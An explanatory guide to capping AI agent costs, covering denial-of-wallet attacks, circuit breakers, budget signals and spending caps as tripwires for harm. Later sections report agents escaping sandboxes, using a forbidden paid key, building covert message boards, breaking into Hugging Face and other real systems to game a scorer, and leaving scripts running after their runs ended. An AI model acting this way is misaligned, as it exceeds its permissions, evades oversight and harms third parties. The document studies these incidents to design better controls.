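A prepaid balance caps spending only if it doesn't refill automatically. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had set a token account to add $1,000 from a payment card whenever it was empty. Lichtenberg reports that Jenkins was using a coding agent from a phone at dinner and found that the weekend's work had cost $1,000. Many of Maxio's staff need approval to spend above a limit, but Jenkins had no such limit.

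Google offers a monthly maximum for automatic recharging, so the balance can refill automatically while spending still has a cap. Without such a maximum, the balance limits spending only if automatic recharging is turned off.

A provider can also raise its own limit. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of A$10 (about US$7), but it only sent alerts. Overnight, an attacker made more than 60,000 requests to Google's models, and the bill reached A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400).

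Davies says nobody stole the key that headlines about the case describe as forgotten. Months earlier, Davies had published a small web service from Google's AI Studio with the key stored inside it. The attacker found the service's public address and sent requests to it, and Google's software added the key to each one. Keeping the key secret therefore gave no protection, because anyone who found the address could run up charges through it.

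The account's tier had a $2,000 limit that should have stopped the spending. But when the bill passed $1,000 during the attack, Google automatically moved the account to the next tier, where the limit is between $20,000 and $100,000. The attacker's spending had helped the account qualify. By the time Davies saw the alert, Google had charged A$10,000 to the card, and it charged another A$15,000 during the conversation with customer support. Google apparently waived the charge later.

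Tier limits like this are common. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that accounts move to higher tiers automatically as they spend more. Anthropic's tiers allow $500, $1,000 and $200,000 a month, so the last step raises the maximum 200-fold. Providers design these tiers partly to let growing customers spend more, so they protect small customers poorly compared with a limit the customer sets, which doesn't rise automatically.

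A spending cap holds only if nobody removes it. If a customer lifts a Google Cloud cap to get a service working again, the cap won't take effect again that month unless the customer also raises the amount. Somebody who lifts it for an urgent job may leave the account without a cap for three weeks. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its Google Cloud caps. Agents should not have permission to lift or raise caps, or to move projects between billing accounts.

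### Attacks on the bill

The attack on Davies's account was a denial-of-wallet attack, in which an attacker makes somebody else pay for a large amount of computing. It is related to denial of service, where an attacker sends so many requests that a system stops working. Microsoft notes that OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, covers denial of wallet under "unbounded consumption".

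Agents make this kind of attack easy. A one-line request to a public agent can start a forty-step run that costs the owner $24.60. The attacker may want to cause damage or get free use of a good model. A thief can resell or use a stolen model key immediately, whereas turning a stolen cloud account key into money used to take some work, such as renting machines to mine cryptocurrency.

InfoQ reports such a theft from a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took its keys from a rented machine and spent $14,000 in a day on Anthropic's models through Bedrock. The agency had expected to pay less than $100 for the small chatbot it had built, which needed only Haiku, but its keys worked with every model. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have made the attack slower and cheaper, and temporary keys would have been less useful to a thief.

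A hard cap limits the loss but lets an attacker cause an outage by using up the budget. If a public agent on the expensive tier has a shared cap of $1,000 a month, an attacker can use it up with only 41 runs, and everyone else loses the service until the next month. If several services share a cap, one attack can stop them all. For example, when a Gemini account reaches its tier limit or runs out of prepaid credit, every project on that account stops.

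Smaller caps within the shared $1,000 cap make it harder for one attacker to use up the whole budget and cut off everyone else. With a limit of $50 per user, the attacker needs 20 accounts instead of one. New accounts are often free, so the owner can also limit all new users to a combined $300 and keep the other $700 for established customers. A public demonstration should have its own project and billing account, separate from the main business. Daily caps also help, because a service that reaches its cap is available again the next day.

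Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that hard caps should be the default and customers should have to opt out. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That seems right for experiments, internal tools and most small companies. A business that loses more than $10,000 in an hour of downtime might reasonably choose an alert and a person on call instead, but it would still benefit from caps on each run and user.

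The owner should also check what the provider does to a service when it enforces a cap. OpenAI and Anthropic only refuse calls, so the owner loses only time. AWS's project limit stops every resource in the project, and if nobody acts within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. An optional control stops the most expensive resources about four days before the project would reach its limit. If one of them is a customised model on Bedrock, AWS may delete the model, and the customer then has to pay to train it again.

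## Stopping or redirecting a run

A spending cap stops a bad run only after it has used up its budget. If an agent with a $30 cap gets stuck after spending $2, it can still waste $28. Stopping sooner requires a circuit breaker, which blocks further calls once a warning sign appears, until a test or a person allows them again. But the same signs often appear in runs that would have succeeded.

### Closed, open and half-open

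Engineers first used circuit breakers in software to stop programs from calling a server that was already failing. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that calls can flow. The breaker has three states:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the server.
- Half-open: after a wait, the breaker lets a test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

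An agent can use this kind of breaker for its tools, but the breaker does little to limit the bill. When it refuses a tool call, the agent still makes another paid model call to process the refusal and choose the next step. If the model keeps choosing the same tool, the loop runs faster than before because the refusals arrive instantly.

A circuit breaker for an agent run can't rely on errors, because every call in a runaway run may succeed. It also can't allow calls again just because time has passed. A server may recover during the wait, but an agent that resumes with the same history and the same broken tool will probably get stuck again. In TokenOps, Microsoft's cost-control system, an open breaker blocks all later calls in the run until an operator resumes the run.

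A half-open state is still useful once something has changed, for example after a person repairs the tool. The agent can then take a few steps before a check for progress. In the running example, five steps on the expensive tier after step 40 cost about $5.30 without caching.

### Choosing a trigger

No single warning sign covers every kind of runaway run:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it may interrupt |
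|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of spending | Fast loops, many agents at once | Slow, steady waste | A justified escalation, a busy hour |
| Repeated actions | Identical calls, alternating pairs | Loops that vary their wording | Waiting for a build, similar jobs in a batch |
| No measurable progress | Varied but useless work | Wrong work that looks like progress | A long search before a short fix |
| Jump in escalation | Drift, attacks, faults that promote many jobs | Loops that stay on one tier | An unusually hard batch |

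AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends detecting spending spikes within minutes, using thresholds of two and three standard deviations from normal. If spending followed a bell curve and the system checked it every five minutes, the lower threshold would cause six or seven false alarms a day, and the higher one would cause one every two or three days. Agents' costs are more uneven than that, so the real numbers would probably be higher.

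Escalation alone can set off a rate trigger, even if nothing is wrong. In the running example, the first step on the cheap tier costs about 2 cents and the fortieth on the expensive tier costs about $1, or 45 times as much. The threshold should therefore depend on the tier and the length of the context. A rate trigger can also miss slow waste. Amazon's failed coding project averaged about $12,000 a day for months and might never have looked like a spike.

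A sudden increase in context can give an earlier warning. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up an agent's bill, describes a trigger that compares the size of each input with the one before. If a tool returned a 125,000-token research paper, this trigger could stop the run before the model read the paper, but the size comparison wouldn't show whether the agent needed it.

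Repeated actions are easy to detect when they are identical. The detector in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, fires when an action gives the same result four times or an error three times, or when two actions alternate for six cycles. By default, OpenRouter's detector treats two calls as the same only if all their inputs match, so an agent that changes one word of its search query each time would not set it off. *AgentStop* (2026) instead measures how much of one step's text reappears in the next. This can catch reworded repeats, but a batch of similar jobs would also score highly.

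Users of the coding program Cursor have reported false alarms from its loop detection. *Too aggressive loop detection*, a forum post, describes an agent that Cursor stopped while it was trying to work around a button off the edge of the page. The user resumed the run, but Cursor soon stopped it again and gave no option to resume. *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* reports that Cursor also cut off an answer that gave an internet address in binary, because the address contained a long run of zeros. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* warns that strict settings can block legitimate repeated calls, and OpenClaw leaves the feature off by default.

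A progress trigger can catch loops in which the agent varies its actions. *DynSTEER* (2026), a system that reviews agents while they work, attributed two-thirds of its stopped runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, to a lack of progress. Stopping early would have saved 8.4% of all steps on those tasks and 17.7% on a set of tool-use tasks. But somebody has to choose a measure of progress for each kind of task, such as tests passed or items finished. An agent looking for a difficult bug may show no progress by these measures until its last few steps.

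A trained predictor can replace such rules. *StopLoss* (2026) learns to predict failure from short stretches of an agent's actions and their results. *E-valuator* (2025) lets a developer cap the share of successful runs stopped by mistake. With the cap at 30%, it cut off failing attempts at maths problems after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for other methods. Few developers would accept losing up to 30% of successful runs to save one or two steps.

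A jump in the escalation rate is easiest to see across many runs. If 20% of runs normally escalate, nine or more in 20 will do so by chance about 1% of the time. If the rate rose to 50%, a breaker that trips at nine escalations would detect the change within 20 runs about three times in four. The breaker can refuse new escalations while work on the cheap tier continues. It would detect an expired key that moved every hourly job to Opus, which ThakiCloud's promotion rule allows.

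Even a fairly accurate trigger will stop many healthy runs, because most runs are healthy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are stuck, and a trigger stops 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would stop 45 stuck runs and about 48 healthy ones. *FinOps for AI Agents* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a talk about TokenOps, describes a preview mode that records what each policy would have done but takes no action. Developers can use it to count false alarms before they let a policy interrupt real work.

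### Steering before stopping

Many stops are mistakes, so it often makes sense to try changing how the agent works before halting it. Microsoft calls this steering. OpenRouter can respond to a loop by recording it, blocking the repeated call or ending the run.

Limiting output is the mildest change, but it saves little late in a long run. At step 40 of the running example, a call on the expensive tier costs about $1, of which output is 2.5 cents. With caching, the call costs about 15 cents, and output is 17% of that. A lower output limit is more useful for keeping the next call within the remaining budget.

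Shortening the context saves more, but it can erase the agent's record of what it has already tried. OpenClaw has a separate guard for this, on by default. After the software summarises a long history and retries, the guard stops the run if the agent keeps making the same call and getting the same result.

A cheaper model saves the most per step, but it can prolong a loop if it can't finish the task. Suppose the running example has used the expensive model for 30 steps and has $5 left. Without caching, that covers five more steps on the expensive model or forty on the cheap one. If the agent is stuck, it spends most of the $5 either way, but on the cheap model it takes eight times as many useless steps, each of which may send a message or change a file.

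In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the smaller model fixed 11% of faulty programs without a cap. With a cap, it fixed none in 108 runs and used up its budget every time. These runs did not test switching partway through a task, because the model worked on each task from the start. But a model that can't do a task is unlikely to do better with another model's unfinished work.

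A downgrade should therefore happen at most once per run and come with a small limit on further steps. It should also turn off automatic escalation. Otherwise, one rule may move the agent to the cheap model to save money and another may move it back when the work fails a check.

OpenRouter can also give a stuck agent one turn on a stronger model and then return it to the cheap one. The developer can limit the number of these turns in a conversation, and the count continues if the conversation pauses and resumes.

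### Telling the agent its budget

Telling an agent how much it has left costs almost nothing, and an early experiment found that it helped. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-research agents a running count of the searches and page visits they had used and had left. On a set of difficult questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as follows:

| Limit for each tool | Running count | Correct answers | Cost per question |
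|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The agent with the count matched the accuracy of the one with a limit of 100 at 31% lower cost. But it spent 31% more than the other agent with a limit of 10, and slightly more per correct answer (about 53 cents compared with 50). The count seems to have led the agent to use more of its allowance, which is useful if the allowance is well chosen but doesn't save money by itself.

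The extra text also included advice on using the budget, so the improvement may not have come from the count. Nabi and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing a sentence about the budget with a neutral one of similar length. Their main model attempted 136 small program repairs four times under each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts:

| Condition | Programs fixed | Tokens per run |
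|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, nothing added | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per fixed program to about a twelfth. Stating the cap seemed to help compared with adding nothing, but the neutral sentence, which said that the task was part of a batch of evaluations, helped at least as much. Updating the agent on its remaining budget at every turn made no difference either. It is unclear why the neutral sentence helped, but mentioning evaluations may have affected the model.

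The two studies may be compatible, since an agent can easily count ten searches but can't see how many tokens it has used. Nabi and colleagues also used small open models on short tasks, and stronger models may respond differently.

Training can make agents respond better to a budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested this in an Apple study, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They told two small models their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training that penalised overspending improved both compliance and success within budget. With a tight limit on steps, the trained agents learned to make more tool calls per step. No training method produced perfect compliance, and the one that generally came closest did so with some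 loss of success, perhaps because the agent became too cautious near the limit.

Models are also poor at recognising when a task is beyond their budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models after each step how much more they would need to finish, or whether the task was impossible. All five tended to underestimate what they needed. In runs that failed, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget.

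Stopping whenever the model answered "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If a fifth of tasks in the running example failed at a cost of $27.06 each, stopping early would save $1.52 to $3.46 per task, averaged over all tasks. If a correct result is worth $100, the lost successes would cost an average of $1.60 to $4.20 per task. At these values, early stopping roughly breaks even, and it is more worthwhile when failures are more common or correct results are worth less.

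### Why an instruction is not a limit

In the test by Nabi and colleagues, the agent that was told its token cap but not held to it used six times the cap. Some Claude models can see a countdown of their budget, but Anthropic's *Task budgets* documentation calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or stop early.

The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text once, while the provider charges for the history every time the agent's software resends it. The forty-step example would use about 80,000 tokens of such a budget, but the provider would bill for 2.36 million input tokens. If the developer updates the remaining figure on every request, that also invalidates the cache.

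Improvado, which sells marketing software, was running a benchmark that was supposed to stay within a subscription. The prompt told the agent not to use a certain paid key, but when the agent ran into an obstacle, it found the key in a settings file and rewrote its test program to use it. That night cost Improvado $1,768. The Codex agent that switched to a paid key had been given no such instruction.

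Removing the key from the file cut Improvado's daily spending from about $278 to under $2. The company now recommends a separate capped key for each task and an alert on hourly spending, since a monthly alert may not trigger for days.

### Microsoft's test of TokenOps

TokenOps combines steering with enforced limits. Ordinary code applies its ten policies, so the model never decides whether its own run should stop. When Microsoft gave a research agent a search tool with garbled results, three policies acted in order:

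1. At about 80% of the budget, the system switched to a cheaper model and told the agent to answer from what it had.
2. When the next call's worst-case cost exceeded the remaining budget, the system capped that call's output.
3. When spending reached the cap, the system halted the run.

The other seven policies cover narrower problems. They limit the number of steps and parallel calls, shorten long contexts, and store oversized tool results outside the context. They also handle malformed tool calls, endlessly repeating text, and repeated actions that make no progress. For repeated actions, the system first sends the agent a correction and halts the run only if the repetition continues.

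Microsoft compared runs with and without these policies in 27 trials, using scenarios for the agents Browser Use and MetaGPT. The mean cost fell by 78.9%, from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The number of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26.

The test was very small, and the total saving was $1.45. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 48% to 81% without the policies and 82% to 99% with them, so the improvement is probably not luck. But repeated trials of a few scenarios give less information than 27 unrelated tasks would. The baseline for TokenOps is also unclear. Microsoft's post says it was no cost control, while in their talk Chawla and Koul compared the success figures with simple throttling.

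Finishing within the cap also doesn't mean the answer was correct. An agent that has to answer from incomplete search results may finish cheaply and be wrong. Some of the nine runs that missed the target without TokenOps may have produced good answers at a higher price. Microsoft acknowledges that its policies can't judge correctness. A better test would have somebody grade the answers from both groups without knowing which system produced them. Nabi and colleagues did check their results with automated tests, and found that the cap lowered success considerably.

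### Halting and resuming safely

A halted run should keep its work so that little is lost if the stop was a mistake. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to agents that Anthropic hosts, demonstrates this with a research agent capped at 10 cents. The agent spent 12 cents because the system lets the current model request finish before pausing the session. The files and conversation remained, and when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished the report for a total of $1.83. A developer can add this kind of cap only when creating the session.

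The conversation also has to remain usable. If the system stops a run before a tool call finishes, the history contains a request with no result. OpenRouter adds an error message as the result so the agent can resume later.

Actions outside the conversation are harder to handle. Suppose a run halts just after the agent has asked a payment service to send $200. If the agent resumes with no record of the reply, it may pay again. The program should record each action before it starts and again when it finishes. When the run resumes, the program should check with the service about any action without a recorded result. A reply in the developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro* suggests combining such a record with idempotency keys, as is done for retries after a timeout.

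Subagents, scheduled wake-ups and rented machines can keep costing money after the model is halted. Ordinary code should stop or pause them, because the halted agent has no budget left to clean up. The same code can save a short report with the reason for the halt, the last few calls, unfinished actions and total spending.

Many systems have a supervisor, a program that restarts anything that stops unexpectedly. It may treat a deliberately halted run as a crash and restart it. If this happens every hour and each restart gets a new $30 budget, the cost can reach $720 a day. The run's shared record should include the halt and the money already spent, and a restarted agent should check that record before its first model call.

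Anthropic's hosted system can notify a supervisor program when a session reaches its cap, and the program can then raise the cap. This helps with tasks that often need slightly more, but if the program always raises the cap, there is no limit. Allowing one automatic increase, up to a fixed maximum, is a reasonable compromise.

The person responsible for the budget should decide whether to resume a halted run. They should record what has changed since the halt and approve a fixed number of steps. The agent's account should not have permission to clear a halt or edit the record. If nobody responds, the run should stay halted, and the system should release rented machines after a set time.

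### Acceptance tests

A reviewer can test these controls with a small cap and a dummy model that always makes the same choice. The following tests use the limits suggested earlier:

| Test | What the reviewer does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that always fails | Makes one tool return a timeout every time | The agent stops after three attempts, reports the fault and never escalates |
| A checker that always rejects | Makes the check fail every result | After one cheap attempt and one expensive one, the run ends and reports failure |
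| Parallel subagents at the cap | Leaves enough budget for one call, then starts ten subagents in two processes | Exactly one call goes out, and total spending stays within the cap |
| An unavailable cheap tier | Blocks the cheap model for ten minutes | The agent waits or uses a model at the same price or lower, with no expensive calls |
| A restart after a halt | Halts the run during an action, then lets the supervisor restart it | No model call happens until an authorised person resumes the run, earlier spending still counts, and the action takes place exactly once |

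The first test needs a second version in which the tool fails once and then works, and the agent passes if it finishes the task. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes giving up too early from persisting too long. An agent that stops at the first error would avoid persisting too long but not giving up too early.

In the running example, the run with the failing checker should cost no more than $27.06, the price of one attempt on each tier. In the parallel test, the nine blocked subagents may wait or stop but should not retry in a loop or look for another key.

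The reviewer should then repeat the tests with the real model, because its choices vary from run to run. If a control fails in one run out of ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while the chance that 20 tests all miss it is about 12%.

A system that interrupts runs too readily could still pass most of these tests. The reviewer should therefore include ordinary tasks that resemble loops, such as waiting for a slow build, processing a hundred similar records, and finding a bug that requires a lot of reading. The system passes if the agent finishes every task, or if a person can resume any interrupted one without losing work.

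## Whether a spending cap can detect other kinds of harm

A spending cap also limits what an agent can do, because an agent that can't pay for another model call can't take another step. A cap might therefore stop an agent that starts breaking into other people's computers, even if nobody has noticed what it is doing.

A spending cap used to detect other kinds of harm is a tripwire, a simple measured threshold that stops a system or summons a person when crossed, whatever the cause. It could end a harmful run early, and it could alert somebody that the run is harmful. There is much better evidence for the early stop than for the alert.

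### Where the idea comes from

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires, which are tests that run on an AI system, perhaps without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. He separately discussed limiting a system's computing resources, for example by running it on slow hardware, to keep it weak. A spending cap used as a tripwire combines the two, because it limits the system's resources and also serves as the alarm.

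Companies whose agents have caused harm have mostly chosen remedies other than spending caps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises better isolation, more monitoring of what models write as they reason, and training that teaches agents to stop when a task is impossible. Neither that report nor Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes similar but smaller break-ins by Claude models, mentions spending caps.

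*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Security and Technology (IST), comes closer to the idea. It lists "unauthorized resource acquisition" among the signs that people are losing control of an AI system. IST includes in this category an agent reaching networks and servers that nobody allowed it to use. However, this is a sign for people to watch for rather than a limit in dollars.

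Microsoft compares its TokenOps system with CaMeL, a defence against instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. CaMeL works out the agent's steps from the user's request alone, and ordinary code then prevents later text from changing them. TokenOps has a similar structure, but Microsoft claims only that it controls costs.

### The case for a cap

A spending cap only adds up charges, so it applies equally to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen or predicted. A malware filter, by contrast, has to recognise malware, and a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has to interpret it. Most developers need a cap anyway, and a gateway or the provider can enforce it outside the agent.

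A cap also limits any harm that takes many paid steps. In the running example, $30 buys 45 steps on the expensive tier without caching, so an agent with that cap can't carry out a long attack on its own. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to IST.

Some evidence suggests that agents behave worse the longer they work without success. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each task is to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and began trading ideas on an improvised message board.

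OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. A spending cap is meant to stop agents that keep working on impossible tasks, so it might prevent some misbehaviour before it starts.

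### The case against

Cost is a poor measure of harm. The first call in the running example costs about 23 cents on the expensive tier, and one command in that call could delete a database. IST describes another OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer it worked on, so that it could post its work publicly on GitHub. Its instructions were to post only in Slack. An hour is normal for a coding task, so the time would not have looked suspicious.

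Harmless work can also be very expensive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the Hugging Face incident for the research organisation METR. They used AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, at an estimated cost of $400,000 over six days, or about $67,000 a day. A tripwire based on cost alone would have flagged the investigation as an emergency.

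Many agents can also share the work of an attack. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the 17,600 recorded actions average about 25 per agent. In the running example, 25 steps on the expensive tier cost $11.63 without caching, well under a $30 cap. The agents' full transcripts were far longer than 25 steps, but the actions that harmed Hugging Face may have been a small share of each agent's bill.

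An agent can cause harm without behaving unusually, and a spending cap doesn't check whether its answers are correct. For example, an agent may confidently tell a customer the wrong dose of a medicine while using little time or money. Microsoft cites a study called MAST, which found that more than half of the failures in multi-agent systems came from poor specifications or poor checking.

### Five tests

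Whether a cap is a useful tripwire for a particular harm depends on five things:

| Test | A cap does well if | A cap does badly if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm cost money? | It takes many model calls, or the spending is itself the harm | One command does the damage |
| Does the cost fall on a metered account? | The owner pays for every step | The agent uses free services or other people's computers |
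| Does the signal arrive in time? | The damage builds up over days | The damage takes minutes, or the spending figures are late |
| How often does harmless work trigger it? | Ordinary runs cost about the same | A few ordinary runs cost far more than the rest |
| Can the agent alter the limit? | A separate system enforces it | The agent can change the limit or the record of spending |

A capable agent may change any spending limit it can access, so it must not be able to alter the limit or the spending record, or give itself permission to do so.

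The second test is a particular problem for the sign that IST describes. If an agent takes over somebody else's server, the cost of running the server appears on that person's bill. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and also used a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI's spending records would have included the cost of the model calls that directed this work, but not of the machines.

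### How often an alarm would be right

False alarms are a bigger problem here than with stuck runs, because harmful runs are probably much rarer. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, of which one is harmful. Its cap stops 0.1% of harmless runs and 20% of harmful ones:

harmless runs stopped = 9,999 × 0.1% = about 10 a day

harmful runs stopped = 1 × 20% = 0.2 a day

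share of stops that are true alarms = 0.2 ÷ 10.2 = about 2%

The company would stop a harmful run about once every five days, and four out of five harmful runs would never reach the cap. Lowering the cap would catch more of them but could make each stop weaker evidence of harm. If the lower cap stopped 40% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones, only about 0.4% of the stopped runs would be harmful.

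A 2% rate is still much better than chance. A person who reviewed ten random runs a day would find a harmful one about once every 1,000 days. If they instead reviewed the ten runs that the cap stopped each day, they would find one every five days. At 15 minutes per review, each harmful run would take about 13 hours to find, which many companies would consider worthwhile if the harm was serious.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that harmful runs are much more likely to reach the cap. If they cost no more than other runs, the cap stops 0.1% of them too, and a stopped run is no more likely to be harmful than any other. OpenAI's finding about long runs supports the assumption, but it comes from a test in which the agents' task was to break into software, so it might not apply to harmful runs in an accounts department.

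The assumed rate of harmful runs may also be too high. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into real organisations' systems. If harmful runs were that rare and the stopping rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of stops would be true alarms. Break-ins are probably even rarer in ordinary work, since these tests asked the model to attack computers, but other kinds of harm may be more common.

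### How people discovered the harm

The following table compares how four cases came to light with what a spending cap might have done:

| Case | What revealed it | Would a cap have fired earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security monitoring, then a separate alert at OpenAI | Only a low cap on the whole test |
| Claude's break-ins at two organisations | A review of old transcripts, up to about three months later | Unlikely |
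| Malicious package that Claude published | The package registry's security systems removed it after about an hour | Only by luck |
| Stolen Amazon keys | A charge to the owner's card | Yes, if the spending figures were prompt |

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But they had access to Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network, and they used it to post messages to each other and to get onto the internet. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login keys that somebody had left exposed online.

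The next day, agents uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files and then run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and concerned unusual account activity on its internal network. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen keys, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face had already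 cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI learned from this that its own agents were responsible.

The runs already had budgets, but some were large enough to last for days because OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. A tighter cap on each run might not have ended the project. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and they could read what earlier agents had left.

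A low cap on the whole test could have stopped everything before 11 July. But the test's total cost would have triggered it, so OpenAI would not have learned from it that anything was wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the main message board, which is at most 6% if there were at least 20,000 in total. Somebody who saw only the total bill might reasonably have raised the cap and let the test continue.

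A trigger based on a sudden increase in activity might have done slightly better. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

| Date in July | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

The count rose almost sevenfold on 11 July, but a comparison of daily totals would have shown this only at the end of the day, after the agents had taken full control of one of Hugging Face's servers. An hourly comparison could have shown it sooner. These figures also come from a reconstruction after the attack. Hugging Face was not paying for the agents' model calls, so it had no model bill to show the increase. OpenAI was paying, but the cost was mixed with that of thousands of other runs.

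### When an overload revealed a break-in

The best evidence that a tripwire based on resource use can work comes from a week before the attack. On 4 July the agents made so many requests to Artifactory that it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and the investigation found that agents had gained administrator access. Although nobody had designed the overload as a tripwire, it revealed a serious break-in without anybody having to know what the agents were trying to do.

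The overload alert came late, however. The agents had gained that access on 26 June, and a security tool detected them scanning the internal network on 27 June, eight days before that alert. The staff on call linked the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The response to the overload also fell short. OpenAI removed the shared login, closed the weakness the agents had used and rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages. But the people in charge didn't realise how important the message board was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day. A spending cap would have depended on the same kind of human judgement once it was triggered.

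OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, in which a model reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No alarm based on daily activity could have come that early. But OpenAI made this estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for, so the monitor may work less well on a new kind of incident.

### What an abrupt stop achieved

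At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, which was close to an accidental test of a hard stop. Wijk and colleagues don't know why it happened, but they think some outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not mentioned running out of budget together. All eleven agents they identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning.

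Activity on the board then fell sharply, and the number of actions roughly halved that day. The stop was probably one cause, though the agents had also failed to find what they were looking for. The drop supports the idea that ending runs limits an attack, even if nobody understands what the agents are doing.

The stop came about eight hours after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then, the agents had administrator-level access to read information about one group of servers. The remaining agents kept going until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. A stop 24 hours earlier would have come before the agents found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, although agents that started later might still have found one.

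Budgets can also have an unwanted effect on agents that have nearly used them up. Some long-running agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. An agent near its limit had less to lose, and the rest of the group could use what it learned. Several agents nearing the end of their budgets set up scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had finished. This is another reason to end a run's background programs along with its model calls.

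### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told Claude that the tests were simulations with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet available.

In one incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude broke into the real company's systems in four runs, and it obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, a model that couldn't reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that this target was real.

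A cap would probably not have revealed either incident. Claude used simple methods, such as trying weak passwords, and a single script can scan thousands of addresses without a new model call for each. Anthropic doesn't say what the runs cost, so they may have been expensive for other reasons. But long runs are normal in these tests, and a high bill would not have shown that the victim was real.

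Stopping a run at its first successful connection to an outside address would have been a much better safeguard than a spending cap. None of these test machines should have been able to reach the internet, and harmless runs were unlikely to make such a connection, so false alarms would have been rare. Like a spending cap, this trigger works without interpreting the model's aims, but it measures something much closer to the harm.

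### A cheap action with lasting effects

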